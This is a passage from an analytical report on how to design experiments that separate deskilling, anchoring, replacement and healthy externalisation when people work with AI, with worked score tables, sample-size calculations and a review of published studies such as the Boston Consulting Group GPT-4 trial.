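**Scheduled unaided work** is the most flexible option. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The same sessions can provide both the practice and the data. However, practice helps preserve the skill being measured, so people who have monthly sessions may show no decline while those who have none are losing skill. An employer can check for this by randomly assigning some people to monthly sessions and others to one every six months.

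Some unaided periods should last a week or more, so that the employer can distinguish a brief disruption from losing the AI from a lost skill that takes the analyst several reports to relearn.

Where unaided work would put patients or clients at risk, the tester can use old cases. Endoscopists could look for polyps in recorded colonoscopies, and analysts could work on old company accounts. Everyone can then take the same test, so a change in the patients or the market can't be mistaken for a change in skill. But people know it is a test and may try harder than they would on an ordinary working day. If the Polish endoscopists had simply become less attentive, a test like this might have missed it.

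## Testing the person and the AI together on novel tasks

Old company accounts are a fair test of the analyst alone, but a poor test of the analyst working with her model. The model may have been trained on what later happened to those companies, and could recall the answer instead of working it out. Her current reports aren't a much better test, because she and the model have written so many that they can reuse last quarter's structure and assumptions. The result may look the same whether or not she still understands how the forecast works.

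Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, argue that a loss of skill can stay hidden while tasks are familiar and then become apparent when a task has an unexpected complication or a new structure. This is a good reason for Zhao's rule to concern novel challenges. But Zhao doesn't specify who should find them novel, and the choice affects what a tester can learn.

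### Novel to the person, to the AI or to both

| Novel to | Example for the analyst | What a good joint score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The person only | Her first valuation of an insurer, by a textbook method | The AI did the work |
| The AI only | A forecast that depends on a rule her firm has used for years but never published | She supplied what the AI lacked |
| Both | Accounts under a standard that came into force last month | Either of them worked it out, or they did so together |

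If a task is novel only to the person, the pair can do well through the AI's ability alone. The analyst could score well by copying the model's valuation of the insurer. Such tasks are still useful for testing her without the AI, because she can't rely on remembered routines.

A task that is novel only to the AI is a better test of whether the person still contributes, because she has to notice that the AI's answer is wrong and supply what is missing. If she has stopped contributing, the pair will do as badly as the AI alone.

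Tasks that are novel to both the person and the AI are probably closest to what Zhao has in mind. Most people do worse on new tasks than on familiar ones, so a fall in the joint score is not by itself evidence of deskilling. The tester has to give the same tasks to people with no history of using AI and compare the two groups.

The novel tasks should all still require the function being tested. Externalisation concerns something the analyst used to do alone, so forecasting for an unfamiliar kind of company is a reasonable test, but working on a legal contract isn't.

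### How to build novel tasks

A tester can change a rule, for example by giving everyone the accounts of a real company and telling them to count all leases of more than two years as debt. The tester should choose companies for which the old and new rules give different answers, since otherwise someone who ignores the instruction will still be right. A wrong answer that fits the old rule then suggests habit, while other errors suggest confusion.

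A novel task can also combine familiar steps in a new way. The analyst may know how to treat an acquisition and a change of reporting currency, but may never have met both in the same year. The tester should also test each step separately, because somebody who can't handle an acquisition will fail the combined task even if its novelty causes no trouble. Di Santi and Florida's computer simulation similarly separates tests that change the mix of task types from tests that make familiar tasks harder. A person may cope well with only one of these changes.

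The third option is material that appeared after the model's training ended, such as company accounts published last week. The tester has to switch off web search and check that participants haven't already read about the company. Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known, so it is quicker to ask for something that already has an answer, such as an error in the accounts.

A model may have memorised older material, even if it looks obscure. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes evidence from a well-known programming benchmark in which models had to fix bugs in real software. The models could name the file containing a bug from its description alone far more often for the benchmark's own projects than for others, which suggests that they had memorised parts of those projects. A tester can run a similar check by removing the figures needed to solve the task. If the model still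 gives the right answer, it has probably memorised the case.

The best material for a task that is novel only to the AI is private knowledge, such as an unpublished house rule or something the analyst learned on a factory visit. The model may keep a memory of her past conversations, so the tester should check that she hasn't already shared this knowledge with it.

### Testing the AI alone, and testing it again

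A novel task may still be easy for the AI. A model may easily apply an accounting rule it has never seen, for example, so the tester has to run the AI alone to learn how hard the task is for it. The tester can also use the AI's score to detect replacement, as with familiar tasks.

The AI should get the same materials as the participants and a plain instruction to do the task. If a researcher perfects the prompt, the score no longer measures what the AI can do without human help. If the model has a memory of the analyst's work, the tester should run it both with and without that memory. Otherwise, a difference between her joint score and a newcomer's could come from what the model has stored about her rather than from a change in her.

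One run per task is too few to show which tasks the AI can't do. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 candidate tasks. A tester who runs each task once and keeps the 20 or so failures will believe that the model can't do any of them, but it will solve about ten on the next run. This is regression to the mean again, and selecting tasks on one set of runs and measuring the AI's score on another avoids it.

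Even carefully selected tasks go out of date as models improve. When researchers released GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model 39%. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, new models had passed the experts within roughly a year. The tester should therefore use the same version of the model for the whole test, and measure any other version's score without human help before using the tasks with it. It also helps to keep some unused tasks in reserve and out of any service that trains on its users' conversations.

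### Augmentation and synergy

With scores for the person, the AI and the pair, a tester can calculate two different gains:

augmentation = C − H

synergy = C − max(H, A)

Augmentation means that the pair beats the unaided person, and synergy means that it beats whichever of the two does better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning by Goh and colleagues. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, physicians without it had 74%, and GPT-4 alone had 92%. Augmentation was 2 points, which could easily be chance, and synergy was −16 points.

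The older benchmark for such results is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. Human-AI pairs did better than unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Pairs beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger party, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Most of the AI systems were simple classifiers, so these figures may not apply to language models.

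In their 2026 analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern, with synergy of −0.35 across 54 experiments. Without the eight most unusual experiments, the estimate shrinks to −0.20. The intervals of the two analyses overlap widely, so we can't conclude that synergy has got worse since 2024. Synergy was greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is encouraging for externalisation because it often involves such a division. But nobody assigned the division at random across these studies, so it may have been more common in tasks that suited it.

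Under externalisation, the pair should do better than the AI alone and no worse than unaided people, so clearly negative synergy is evidence against externalisation. These averages are indirect evidence, because most such experiments give people an AI for a single session, and people may learn to work with it better over a year.

Small studies also tend to underestimate synergy. Suppose the person and the AI would each average 70 alone in the long run, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 71.7, so if the pair also averages 70 together, it will appear to lose about 1.7 points.

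A better AI can also reduce synergy while improving the results. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by 32 points, but people with GPT-4o beat people with Llama by only about six. The score to beat rose by more than that, from 55.5% (unaided people) to 71% (GPT-4o alone), so synergy fell by nearly ten points. An employer would still be right to prefer the better model, so synergy is more useful for finding out whether the person contributes than for choosing an AI.

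### Consultants who did better without GPT-4

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, designed a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. They ran the experiment in 2023 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group and first circulated the results that year. About half the consultants did product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, and those who could use it worked faster and produced clearly better work.

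The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers based the task on a case of the kind the firm uses in job interviews. It included a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders, which contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when it had all the material. The researchers tested and revised the task several times to make sure that consultants could solve it but GPT-4 could not without a lot of guidance.

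All the consultants first worked on a similar case, about sales channels, without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do the brand case with GPT-4, with GPT-4 and a short training course on using it, or without AI.

| Group | People | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and training | 125 | 60.0% |

The two GPT-4 groups combined were right 65% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the group without AI. That is a drop of 19 percentage points (the 95% interval calculated from the counts is about 11 to 28). The paper's abstract describes the GPT-4 groups as 19% less likely to be right, but the relative drop is 23%. If GPT-4 never helped anybody reach the right answer, it misled nearly a quarter of the people who would have found it alone. The training may have made things worse, although the difference between the two GPT-4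 groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

This pattern points to over-reliance, which here means following the AI where one's own judgement would have been better. Deskilling can't explain it. Access to GPT-4 was randomly assigned, so skill and earlier use of ChatGPT should have been about equal across the groups. The task also took only about half an hour, which is too short for anyone to lose the ability to analyse a business case. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) also attributes the pattern to over-reliance rather than ignorance of the task.

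In terms of the five scores, the experiment found that C_c was below H_c. An employer who knows only that long-time users do badly with the AI on a hard task might blame the years of use, even though newcomers would have done just as badly. If C_a − C_c is negative, the unaided scores can help show whether long-time users have lost skill or only come to trust the AI more.

We can't tell from over-reliance alone why people followed the AI. The consultants with GPT-4 finished 18% to 30% sooner, which is consistent with them making little effort. They may also have had good reason to trust the model, because it did well on similar-looking work and nobody had told them that this case was different.

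The experiment also shows that judging work by how convincing it sounds can mislead a firm about whether GPT-4 helps its analysts. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, on a scale from 1 to 10. Recommendations made with GPT-4 scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher on average, and they scored higher even among the wrong recommendations.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task of this kind, and that any task may come within reach of a new model. The interval of 11 to 28 points reflects the number of consultants, but not how much the result would vary with other cases. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the Bansal experiment, treating its questions as a sample from all the questions the experimenters could have asked. The finding that pairs beat both the person alone and the AI alone held up for sentiment classification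 but not for logical reasoning. A tester should therefore use many novel tasks, for the same reason that a school experiment needs many classrooms.

### Knowledge that only the person has

A person and an AI together can outperform the AI alone only if the person adds something the AI lacks. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) call this unique human knowledge in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*. Using a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation, they found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their choices more alike, reducing their unique knowledge. The finding concerns choices people made with advice, so it leaves open whether they would still have shown that knowledge when choosing without it.

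If the loss does last, it could escape an ordinary test of unaided skill. Suppose the analyst and her model each answer 100 questions:

| Questions answered correctly | Before the year with AI | After it |
|---|---|---|
| By the model | 70 | 70 |
| By the analyst alone | 60 | 65 |
| By the analyst but not the model | 12 | 5 |
| By at least one of them | 82 | 75 |

Her unaided score has risen by five points, but she has mostly learned to answer questions that the model could already answer, and she has lost seven answers that only she could give. If the pair can only choose between their two answers, its best possible score has fallen from 82 to 75. To detect this, the tester has to compare the analyst's and the model's answers question by question. A comparison group is necessary here too, because her unique knowledge might have gone out of date even if she hadn't used the model.

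The loss can be worse for a group. Suppose nine analysts vote on whether a company will meet its sales target. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time, each analyst becomes more accurate, but the vote's accuracy falls to 80% because all nine now make the same mistakes.

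Fügener and colleagues likewise found in simulations that groups of people who used AI were far less effective than groups who didn't. They suggest personalising the advice, which worked well for both individuals and groups. Testing analysts one at a time would miss the problem, so an employer should also compare the accuracy of the team's combined forecasts with and without AI.

### Separating the ability to work alone from the ability to work with AI

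Joint scores on novel tasks are hard to compare if people get different tasks, since one person may simply have had easier ones. Riedl and Weidmann's method deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each question together with two abilities for each person. In simplified form:

log-odds of a correct answer alone = θ − d

log-odds of a correct answer with AI = κ − d

Here d is the difficulty of the question, θ is the person's ability alone, and κ is the person's ability with AI. Someone with θ = 0 and κ = 1 has a 50% chance of answering a question with d = 0 alone and a 73% chance with AI. For a harder question with d = 1, the chances are 27% and 50%.

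They fitted the model to 11,008 answers to 396 questions. A version with two abilities predicted unseen answers better than a version with one, so skill with AI isn't just ordinary skill plus a fixed bonus. People who did well with AI on questions it could solve alone also tended to do well with it on questions it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80), so the skill doesn't seem to consist of copying either. On questions that the person and the AI would each probably get wrong alone, pairs did 4.6 points better than they would have by always deferring to whichever was more accurate.

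Riedl and Weidmann also used language models to rate how much people's prompts took account of what information the AI had and what it could do. People with higher ratings did better with the AI but not detectably better alone. Writing such prompts may be a skill that grows with practice, but the study didn't follow people over time, and those with higher ratings could differ in other ways.

A tester could study dependence by applying the same model to people with and without an AI history. The differences in average θ and average κ would then correspond to H_a − H_c and C_a − C_c, but would allow for the difficulty of each person's tasks. The method works better for groups than for individuals. Most participants answered only three questions alone, and Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about any one person's rank. The analyst's employer therefore shouldn't use so short a test to decide whether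 she needs training.

### Four summary measures and their weaknesses

Di Santi and Florida propose four measures that combine the scores differently. In their example, an engineer diagnoses faults with 70% accuracy alone, the AI with 80%, and the two together with 92%. They don't give a later unaided score for the engineer, so the last row below uses an assumed score of 67% after a year.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
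|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Amplification Index | (C − max(H, A)) / max(H, A) | 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15 |
| Dependency Ratio, D | A / C | 0.80 / 0.92 = 0.87 |
| Human Reliance Index | 1 − D | 0.13 |
| Human Cognitive Drift Rate | (later H − earlier H) / time | −0.03 a year |

The first measure is synergy as a proportion of the better solo score, and the last, the drift rate, is the change in unaided performance. Reporting both is sensible because a pair can do well while the person is losing skill. But the drift rate is a before-and-after comparison, so attributing a fall to AI also requires a comparison history.

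The Dependency Ratio is harder to defend. It doesn't include the person's unaided score, so it would be 0.87 whether the engineer could diagnose 30% or 78% of faults alone. It also exceeds 1 when the pair does worse than the AI, which makes the Human Reliance Index negative. Di Santi and Florida accept that, in that case, neither measure should be read as a share of the work.

They also label a ratio between 0.8 and 1 "AI-dominated", with a risk of delegation, though they describe their labels as rules of thumb. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so any pair whose AI scores more than 80% alone will have a ratio above 0.8, even if the person corrects all the AI's mistakes. The amplification index is similarly limited, since a perfect pair would reach only 0.05 with an AI that is right 95% of the time.

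So far, Di Santi and Florida have tested the measures only in a simulation. In its first version, simulated workers who used AI performed at the AI's level, and none of 2,640 combinations of settings produced positive amplification. The researchers then added a term that let the worker's skill improve the joint result, and 556 of 1,215 runs produced positive amplification. Both results follow largely from the assumptions they built into the simulation. In studies of real people, it is safer to report C − H, C − A and H_a − H_c separately, each with its interval.

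### When the pair fails at something the person finds easy

Zhao would also accept a certain pattern of failure on novel tasks as refuting the framework's main assumption, at least for the domain in question. In this pattern, the person and the AI together match the person's own work on trained tasks, but systematically fail on related tasks that she handles effortlessly. The AI would then have reproduced her behaviour without the competence behind it. For instance, the AI might forecast retailers' sales just as the analyst would, but go wrong on restaurant chains, where she applies the same reasoning.

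There is a difficulty with this condition, because the person is a member of the pair. If she finds the restaurant forecasts easy, the pair should fail only if she lets the AI do the work or it leads her astray. The consultants did worse with GPT-4 on a case most of them could solve alone, and that was a matter of over-reliance. (It doesn't meet Zhao's condition anyway, since they hadn't worked with a personalised AI for months.)

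The tester therefore needs the AI's score alone on the related tasks as well. Suppose that the analyst scores about 90 alone on both kinds of task, and that the model and the pair also score about 90 on the trained ones. The related tasks could then turn out in four ways:

| AI alone | Pair | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | The AI's competence carries over to related tasks |
| 60 | 90 | It doesn't carry over, but the analyst makes up for it |
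| 60 | 60 | It doesn't carry over, and the analyst follows the AI's errors |
| 90 | 60 | The analyst and the AI work badly together |

Read literally, Zhao's condition covers the last two rows, because the pair fails in both. But the last row is not evidence that the AI lacks the competence. The condition also leaves out the second row, where the pair does well but the AI does lack the competence. It would be better to base the condition only on the AI's score, and to use the pair's score to find out whether the analyst notices the AI's failures.

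People often do worse on unfamiliar tasks too, and Zhao asks only that the AI handle new inputs about as consistently as the person does. If the analyst's score falls from 90 on familiar tasks to 80 on new ones, and the model's falls from 90 to 60, only the extra 20 points count against the model.

The tester should also decide in advance which tasks count as related, preferably by asking experts who haven't seen any results. AI abilities are so uneven that a critic who searches long enough will probably find an easy task that a model fails, and a defender can always reply that the task wasn't related. The tester also needs to set a time limit, because Zhao expects a coupled AI to learn eventually whatever affects behaviour, so a defender could dismiss any failure as temporary. Zhao says that two to three years of study should be enough to confirm or refute the conditions, and a tester could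 use that as the limit.

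## A complete test worked through with numbers

One experiment can produce all five scores and also show whether people stay too close to the AI's answer. It needs several hundred people, so the analyst's firm couldn't run it alone, but a large bank or a group of firms could.

### The design

1. Everyone takes an unaided pretest. The tester then randomly assigns half the people to do their work with the AI and half to do the same work without it.
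2. Both groups carry on like this for six months, the shortest period of mutual adaptation that Zhao accepts as sustained.
3. The AI group loses access a few days before the first test, so that the test doesn't mainly measure the shock of losing it. Everyone then answers novel questions unaided, with a bonus for correct answers.
4. The tester teaches both groups to use the AI.
5. Everyone answers fresh novel questions with the AI. On a random half of the questions, people see the AI's answer straight away. On the other half, they enter their own answer first and can then revise it.
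6. The AI answers all the questions alone, several times over.

The unaided test has to come first, because using the AI would give the control group an AI history. People may then do better on the second test through practice. That affects both groups, so it cancels out in C_a − C_c, but it could make joint scores look better relative to unaided ones. A few warm-up questions before the first test reduce the problem.

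Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that match these scores. The immediate effect, C_c − H_c, is the benefit to someone who gets the AI for the first time. The habituation effect is C_a − C_c. These two add up to the global effect, C_a − H_c, which is Zhao's rule with a control group in place of the person's own past. The skilling effect is H_a − H_c. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm.

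In their own, more elaborate design, some people get the algorithm at randomly staggered dates and others lose it at staggered dates, which shows when an effect sets in. But this spreads participants over many more groups, so each comparison is less precise. None of the four effects involves the AI's score alone or the order in which people see its answer, so a tester who wants to detect replacement or anchoring has to add both.

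### What to fix in advance

The tester should write down the following before anyone takes the test:

- The equivalence margin, which is 5 points in the examples below.
- The contrasts that will decide the diagnosis, and how to score them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues score a contrast as zero only if it passes an equivalence test. They also want a plus or minus to take account of the uncertainty around the estimate. A result that meets neither standard is inconclusive.
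- The questions, and which of them the AI usually gets wrong. One set of AI runs should select the questions and another should supply A.
- The version of the AI, its settings, and whether it keeps a memory of each user.
- Who counts. Everyone should stay in the group they started in, even people in the AI group who hardly used the AI. Only the pretest should decide exclusions, to avoid the problem in the first experiment by Liu and colleagues.
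- What to do about people who leave before the end.

### Teaching the control group to use the AI

If newcomers aren't trained to use the AI, their clumsiness with it can hide a loss. Suppose six months with the AI have lowered the pair's score from 80 to 72. If untrained newcomers score 74, the tester will measure a loss of 2 points instead of 8.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic training sessions when people need a "burn-in" period before they benefit from an algorithm. The same sessions can prepare a control group. The practice questions should cover a different subject from the test. The AI should get some of them wrong, and participants should see the correct answer afterwards. Some training doesn't help, as with the consultants' short course on GPT-4.

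Training can stop when the control group's score levels off, perhaps after a few hours. Much more training would give its members a history of AI use too. The AI group should take the same training, so that it can't cause a difference between the groups. If the control group is still improving during the test, C_c is too low, and the tester should also compare the groups on the later questions alone.

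### Four patterns that all pass Zhao's rule

The scores below are invented and show the percentage of correct answers. C_c is the control group's score when it sees the AI's answer first.

| | H_c | H_a | A | C_c | C_a, AI's answer first | C_a, own judgement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externalisation | 60 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Deskilling | 60 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 72 | 73 |
| Anchoring | 60 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 72 | 78 |
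| Replacement | 60 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The externalisation row includes a loss of unaided skill because people most easily confuse externalisation with deskilling when that loss occurs. In the "deskilling" row, the loss also harms the joint work.

If everyone started at 60, all four groups pass Zhao's rule, since the lowest joint score is 70. The contrasts differ much more. In this table, C_a is the score with the AI's answer first:

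| Contrast | Externalisation | Deskilling | Anchoring | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_a − H_c (Zhao's rule) | +20 | +12 | +12 | +10 |
| H_a − H_c | −10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| C_a − C_c | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| C_a − A | +10 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Own judgement first minus AI's answer first | 0 | +1 | +6 | 0 |

Three contrasts are enough to tell all six pairs of patterns apart. H_a − H_c separates anchoring from the other three, because only the anchoring group performs as well alone as the control group. C_a − C_c separates deskilling from externalisation and from replacement. C_a − A separates externalisation from replacement, whose signs match on all four of Wang and Baiocchi's effects.

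The last row of the table is still necessary. A group could score 60 unaided and 72 with the AI, whether they judged before or after seeing its answer, perhaps because they didn't understand some of the answers. That group would match the anchoring pattern on the first four contrasts without anchoring. The 6-point gain from judging first is the only direct evidence of anchoring here, but it could also come from extra effort, because people who must answer first have to work on the question. The bonus for correct answers should therefore apply to both halves of the test, and a few questions with a number that people know to be random would help confirm the diagnosis.

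A single summary index can hide these differences. Di Santi and Florida's amplification index is 0.14 for externalisation and 0 for replacement, but it is 0.03 for both deskilling and anchoring.

### What happens with a weaker AI

The joint score of 72 for deskilling and anchoring can come from very uneven performance. Suppose people answer 90% of questions correctly when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong. The AI is right on 70% of the questions, so their score is

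0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 63 + 9 = 72.

Now suppose the tester chooses questions on which the AI is right only 40% of the time, but which are no harder for unaided people. If people behave as before, the score falls to

0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 36 + 18 = 54.

The same calculation for all four patterns gives:

| | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Joint score, AI right on 70% | Joint score, AI right on 40% |
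|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externalisation | 92 | 52 | 80 | 68 |
| Deskilling | 90 | 30 | 72 | 54 |
| Anchoring | 90 | 30 | 72 | 54 |
| Replacement | 100 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

Only the externalisation group still scores above the unaided 60, so Zhao's rule now separates it from the other groups. The deskilling and anchoring groups pass whenever the AI is right on at least half the questions, and the replacement group passes whenever the AI is right on at least 60%. A tester who uses a strong AI and ordinary questions will therefore hardly ever see a group fail.

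However, deskilling and anchoring both score 54, so the rule can't tell them apart even with the weaker AI. The other contrasts still separate them, and by more than before. If the control group in the deskilling row performs like the externalisation group, it scores 68, and C_a − C_c goes from −8 to −14. In the anchoring row, the control group also scores 54, so the contrast stays at zero. If judging first raises the anchoring group from 30% to 50% correct when the AI is wrong, and changes nothing when it is right, the effect of order grows from 6 points with the stronger AI to 12 with the weaker one.

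These calculations assume that people don't notice how often the AI is wrong. If they did, they would probably follow it less, and the scores of 54 and 40 would rise. The test should therefore be fairly short and give no feedback. Accuracy should also be reported separately for questions the AI gets right and questions it gets wrong, so that readers can work out what the pair would score with a better or worse AI.

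### How many people the test needs

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report standard deviations of 19 to 22 points for Cabitza and Vicente's medical students on 30 unaided questions. A standard deviation of 20 points is therefore a reasonable assumption. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of D points at the usual 5% level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / D²

people. To have an 80% chance of showing that two groups differ by less than a margin of M points, when they really don't differ at all, each group needs

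n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × 20² / M².

| What the tester wants to show | People per group |
|---|---|
| The unaided score is lower, if the real fall is 10 points | About 65 |
| The joint score is lower, if the real fall is 8 points | About 100 |
| The joint scores are within 5 points of each other | About 275 |
| The fall in the joint score is more than 5 points, if it is really 8 | About 550 |

Detecting deskilling takes far fewer people than establishing externalisation, which requires showing that there is no difference between the groups. With 100 people per group, the test has only about a one-in-ten chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, even if the groups are identical.

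The last row follows from the stricter scoring, in which a minus means that the loss is larger than the margin. A loss of 8 exceeds a margin of 5 by only 3 points, a difference that is hard to detect. A tester with 275 people per group can therefore expect to show that deskilling has lowered the joint score, but will often be unable to show that the loss is large enough to matter.

Measuring the effect of order takes fewer people because everyone answers in both orders. If each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 90 people are enough to detect a 6-point effect.

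Colleagues influence one another, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest that testers may need to randomise whole sites instead of individuals. With offices of ten people and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' scores, the clustering formula multiplies the required sample by 1.45, from 275 people per group to about 400. Adjusting for a pretest that has a correlation of 0.7 with the later score removes about half the variance, which halves the number of people needed.

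The 8-point fall equals 0.4 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in some published trials. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* recommends planning for an effect of only 0.1 to 0.2 in studies of students' ordinary AI use, where people use AI in different ways and researchers can't classify that use perfectly. Here that would be a fall of 2 to 4 points, and detecting it would take between about 400 and 1,600 people per group.

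### When skill loss and anchoring occur together

Suppose people with an AI history score 50 unaided, the control group scores 60, and the AI alone scores 70. The joint scores are:

| | AI's answer first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Without an AI history | 72 | 78 |
| With an AI history | 66 | 72 |

A history of using AI lowers the joint score by 6 points whichever answer comes first, so skill has been lost. Seeing the AI's answer first also lowers the score by 6 points, with or without that history, so there is anchoring too. A tester who always showed the AI's answer first would find only the lost skill, and one who tested only long-time users would find only the anchoring. Neither problem shows up under Zhao's rule, because 66 is still above 60.

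The tester should also check the unaided errors for carry-over before calling the 10-point fall lost skill.

The table also helps in choosing a remedy. Asking people to judge first should raise the joint score from 66 to 72 at once. Practice could add another 6 points if it fully restored the lost skill, but it would take longer and cost more. An employer might reasonably change the order first, then decide whether the remaining loss is worth the practice time.

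A history of AI use could also make people anchor more strongly. If the AI users in this example scored 60 instead of 66 with the AI's answer first, the effect of order would be 12 points for them and 6 for newcomers. If each person answered in only one order, a tester would need about 350 people in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in all, to detect that 6-point difference between the two effects. About 350 people in total are enough when everyone answers in both orders.

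### What can go wrong

All the failures in this table make the harm look smaller than it is. The examples use the deskilling scores, where the real differences are −10 for unaided work and −8 for joint work.

| Failure | Example | Real difference | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret AI use in the unaided test | A fifth of the AI group cheat and score 72 | −10 | −5.6 |
| Secret AI use during the six months | A fifth of the control group lose as much skill as the AI group | −10 | −8 |
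| Model update | The AI group takes the joint test after the AI has improved from 70 to 78 | −8 | −3.2 |
| Ceiling effect | The AI is right on 95% of the questions | −8 | −3 |
| Dropout | A fifth of the AI group leave, who would have averaged 35 | −10 | −6.3 |

**Secret AI use** is rare in some settings and very common in others. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with records of their work on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies. They had used ChatGPT for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the people accounted for 64% of those cases. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey on Prolific and a similar website, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific of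 using AI, but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk.

If both groups cheat equally, the measured effect may shrink only modestly. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI use in 10% of responses reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. A tester would need about a quarter more people to compensate. But the groups in this design probably won't cheat equally. They found that people who used ChatGPT more in daily life were also more likely to use it in studies, so people who have just spent six months with an AI are probably the most tempted.

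Multiple-choice questions don't solve the problem, since about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. A tester can't rely on a ban either. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) summarises evidence that requests and technical hurdles reduce AI use without eliminating it. Xu and Malkin found that blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse data, and they recommend recording keystrokes and pasted text instead. The safest option is to hold the unaided test in a supervised room. During the six months, the tester can block AI services on work computers and ask the control group, in confidence, how often they used AI elsewhere.

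**Model updates** are hard to avoid over six months, because the supplier may change or withdraw the version people started with. Wang and Baiocchi assume a fixed algorithm and acknowledge that language models don't fit that assumption. A tester can use a model that runs on the firm's own machines, or at least give the AI the same hidden questions every month to see whether its score changes. Both groups should take the joint test in the same week with the same version.

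Ceiling effects become more likely as AI improves. The deskilling and control groups differ by only 2 points on questions the AI gets right (90 against 92), but by 22 on questions it gets wrong (30 against 52). A test with few questions the AI gets wrong is therefore poor at detecting deskilling. The tester should run a pilot and add questions the AI fails until they make up at least a third of the test.

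**Dropout** starts with recruitment, because people who rely on AI may refuse to join a study that could take it away. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it paid 57 experienced software developers to do their own tasks, some with AI and some without. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

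Giving everyone the same tasks prevents people from holding back the ones they would rather do with AI. Randomising people instead of tasks has the same advantage, but METR expects it to put off even more of the keenest AI users. Better pay should help recruit them, and a promise of AI access after the test may help too. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 62% of the control group wanted to try the assistant when offered it at the end.

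Once people have left, the tester can still check how much their absence could affect the result. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues filled in the missing answers in the experiment on misconceptions, then repeated the analysis, raising or lowering those answers by up to 30 points in one group at a time. Their main results held. If a modest shift of this kind would change the diagnosis, the tester should call the result inconclusive.

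### A version for a firm that cannot randomise

Suppose the analyst's firm has twelve analysts who all use the model already and can't give it up for six months. The firm can't create a control group that works without the model, but it can randomise when the analysts see the model's answers. For each forecast, the computer randomly shows the analyst the model's figure either immediately or after she enters her own. Everyone keeps the tool, so the firm can run an experiment on anchoring during normal work.

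A larger firm could also randomise how easy the AI is to use, as Wu and colleagues did when they varied the price of AI help with puzzles. Between the first and last phases, people's rate of earning rewards rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The evidence for a difference between no AI and cheap help is weak, and twelve analysts would be far too few to detect a similar difference.

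To measure skill, the firm can plant known errors in work that somebody has already verified, as Gan and Gan (2026) suggest in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. People then look for the errors with and without the AI, and the AI looks for them on its own. The firm should also count false alarms, since an analyst who flags everything will find every error.

Their method measures discrimination by d′. If the person and the AI have independent evidence and combine it perfectly, then

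(d′ together)² = (d′ of the person)² + (d′ of the AI)².

Suppose the analyst alone finds 50% of the planted errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound reports, which gives a d′ of 1.645. The model has a d′ of 2.5, so it finds 80% of the errors with the same rate of false alarms. Together they should reach a d′ of about 3 and find 91%. If they find only 80%, she is adding nothing, although she can find half the errors by herself. Either she defers to the model too much or the two of them notice the same things. Part of the shortfall may also arise because the model gives only a pass or a fail, without its confidence.

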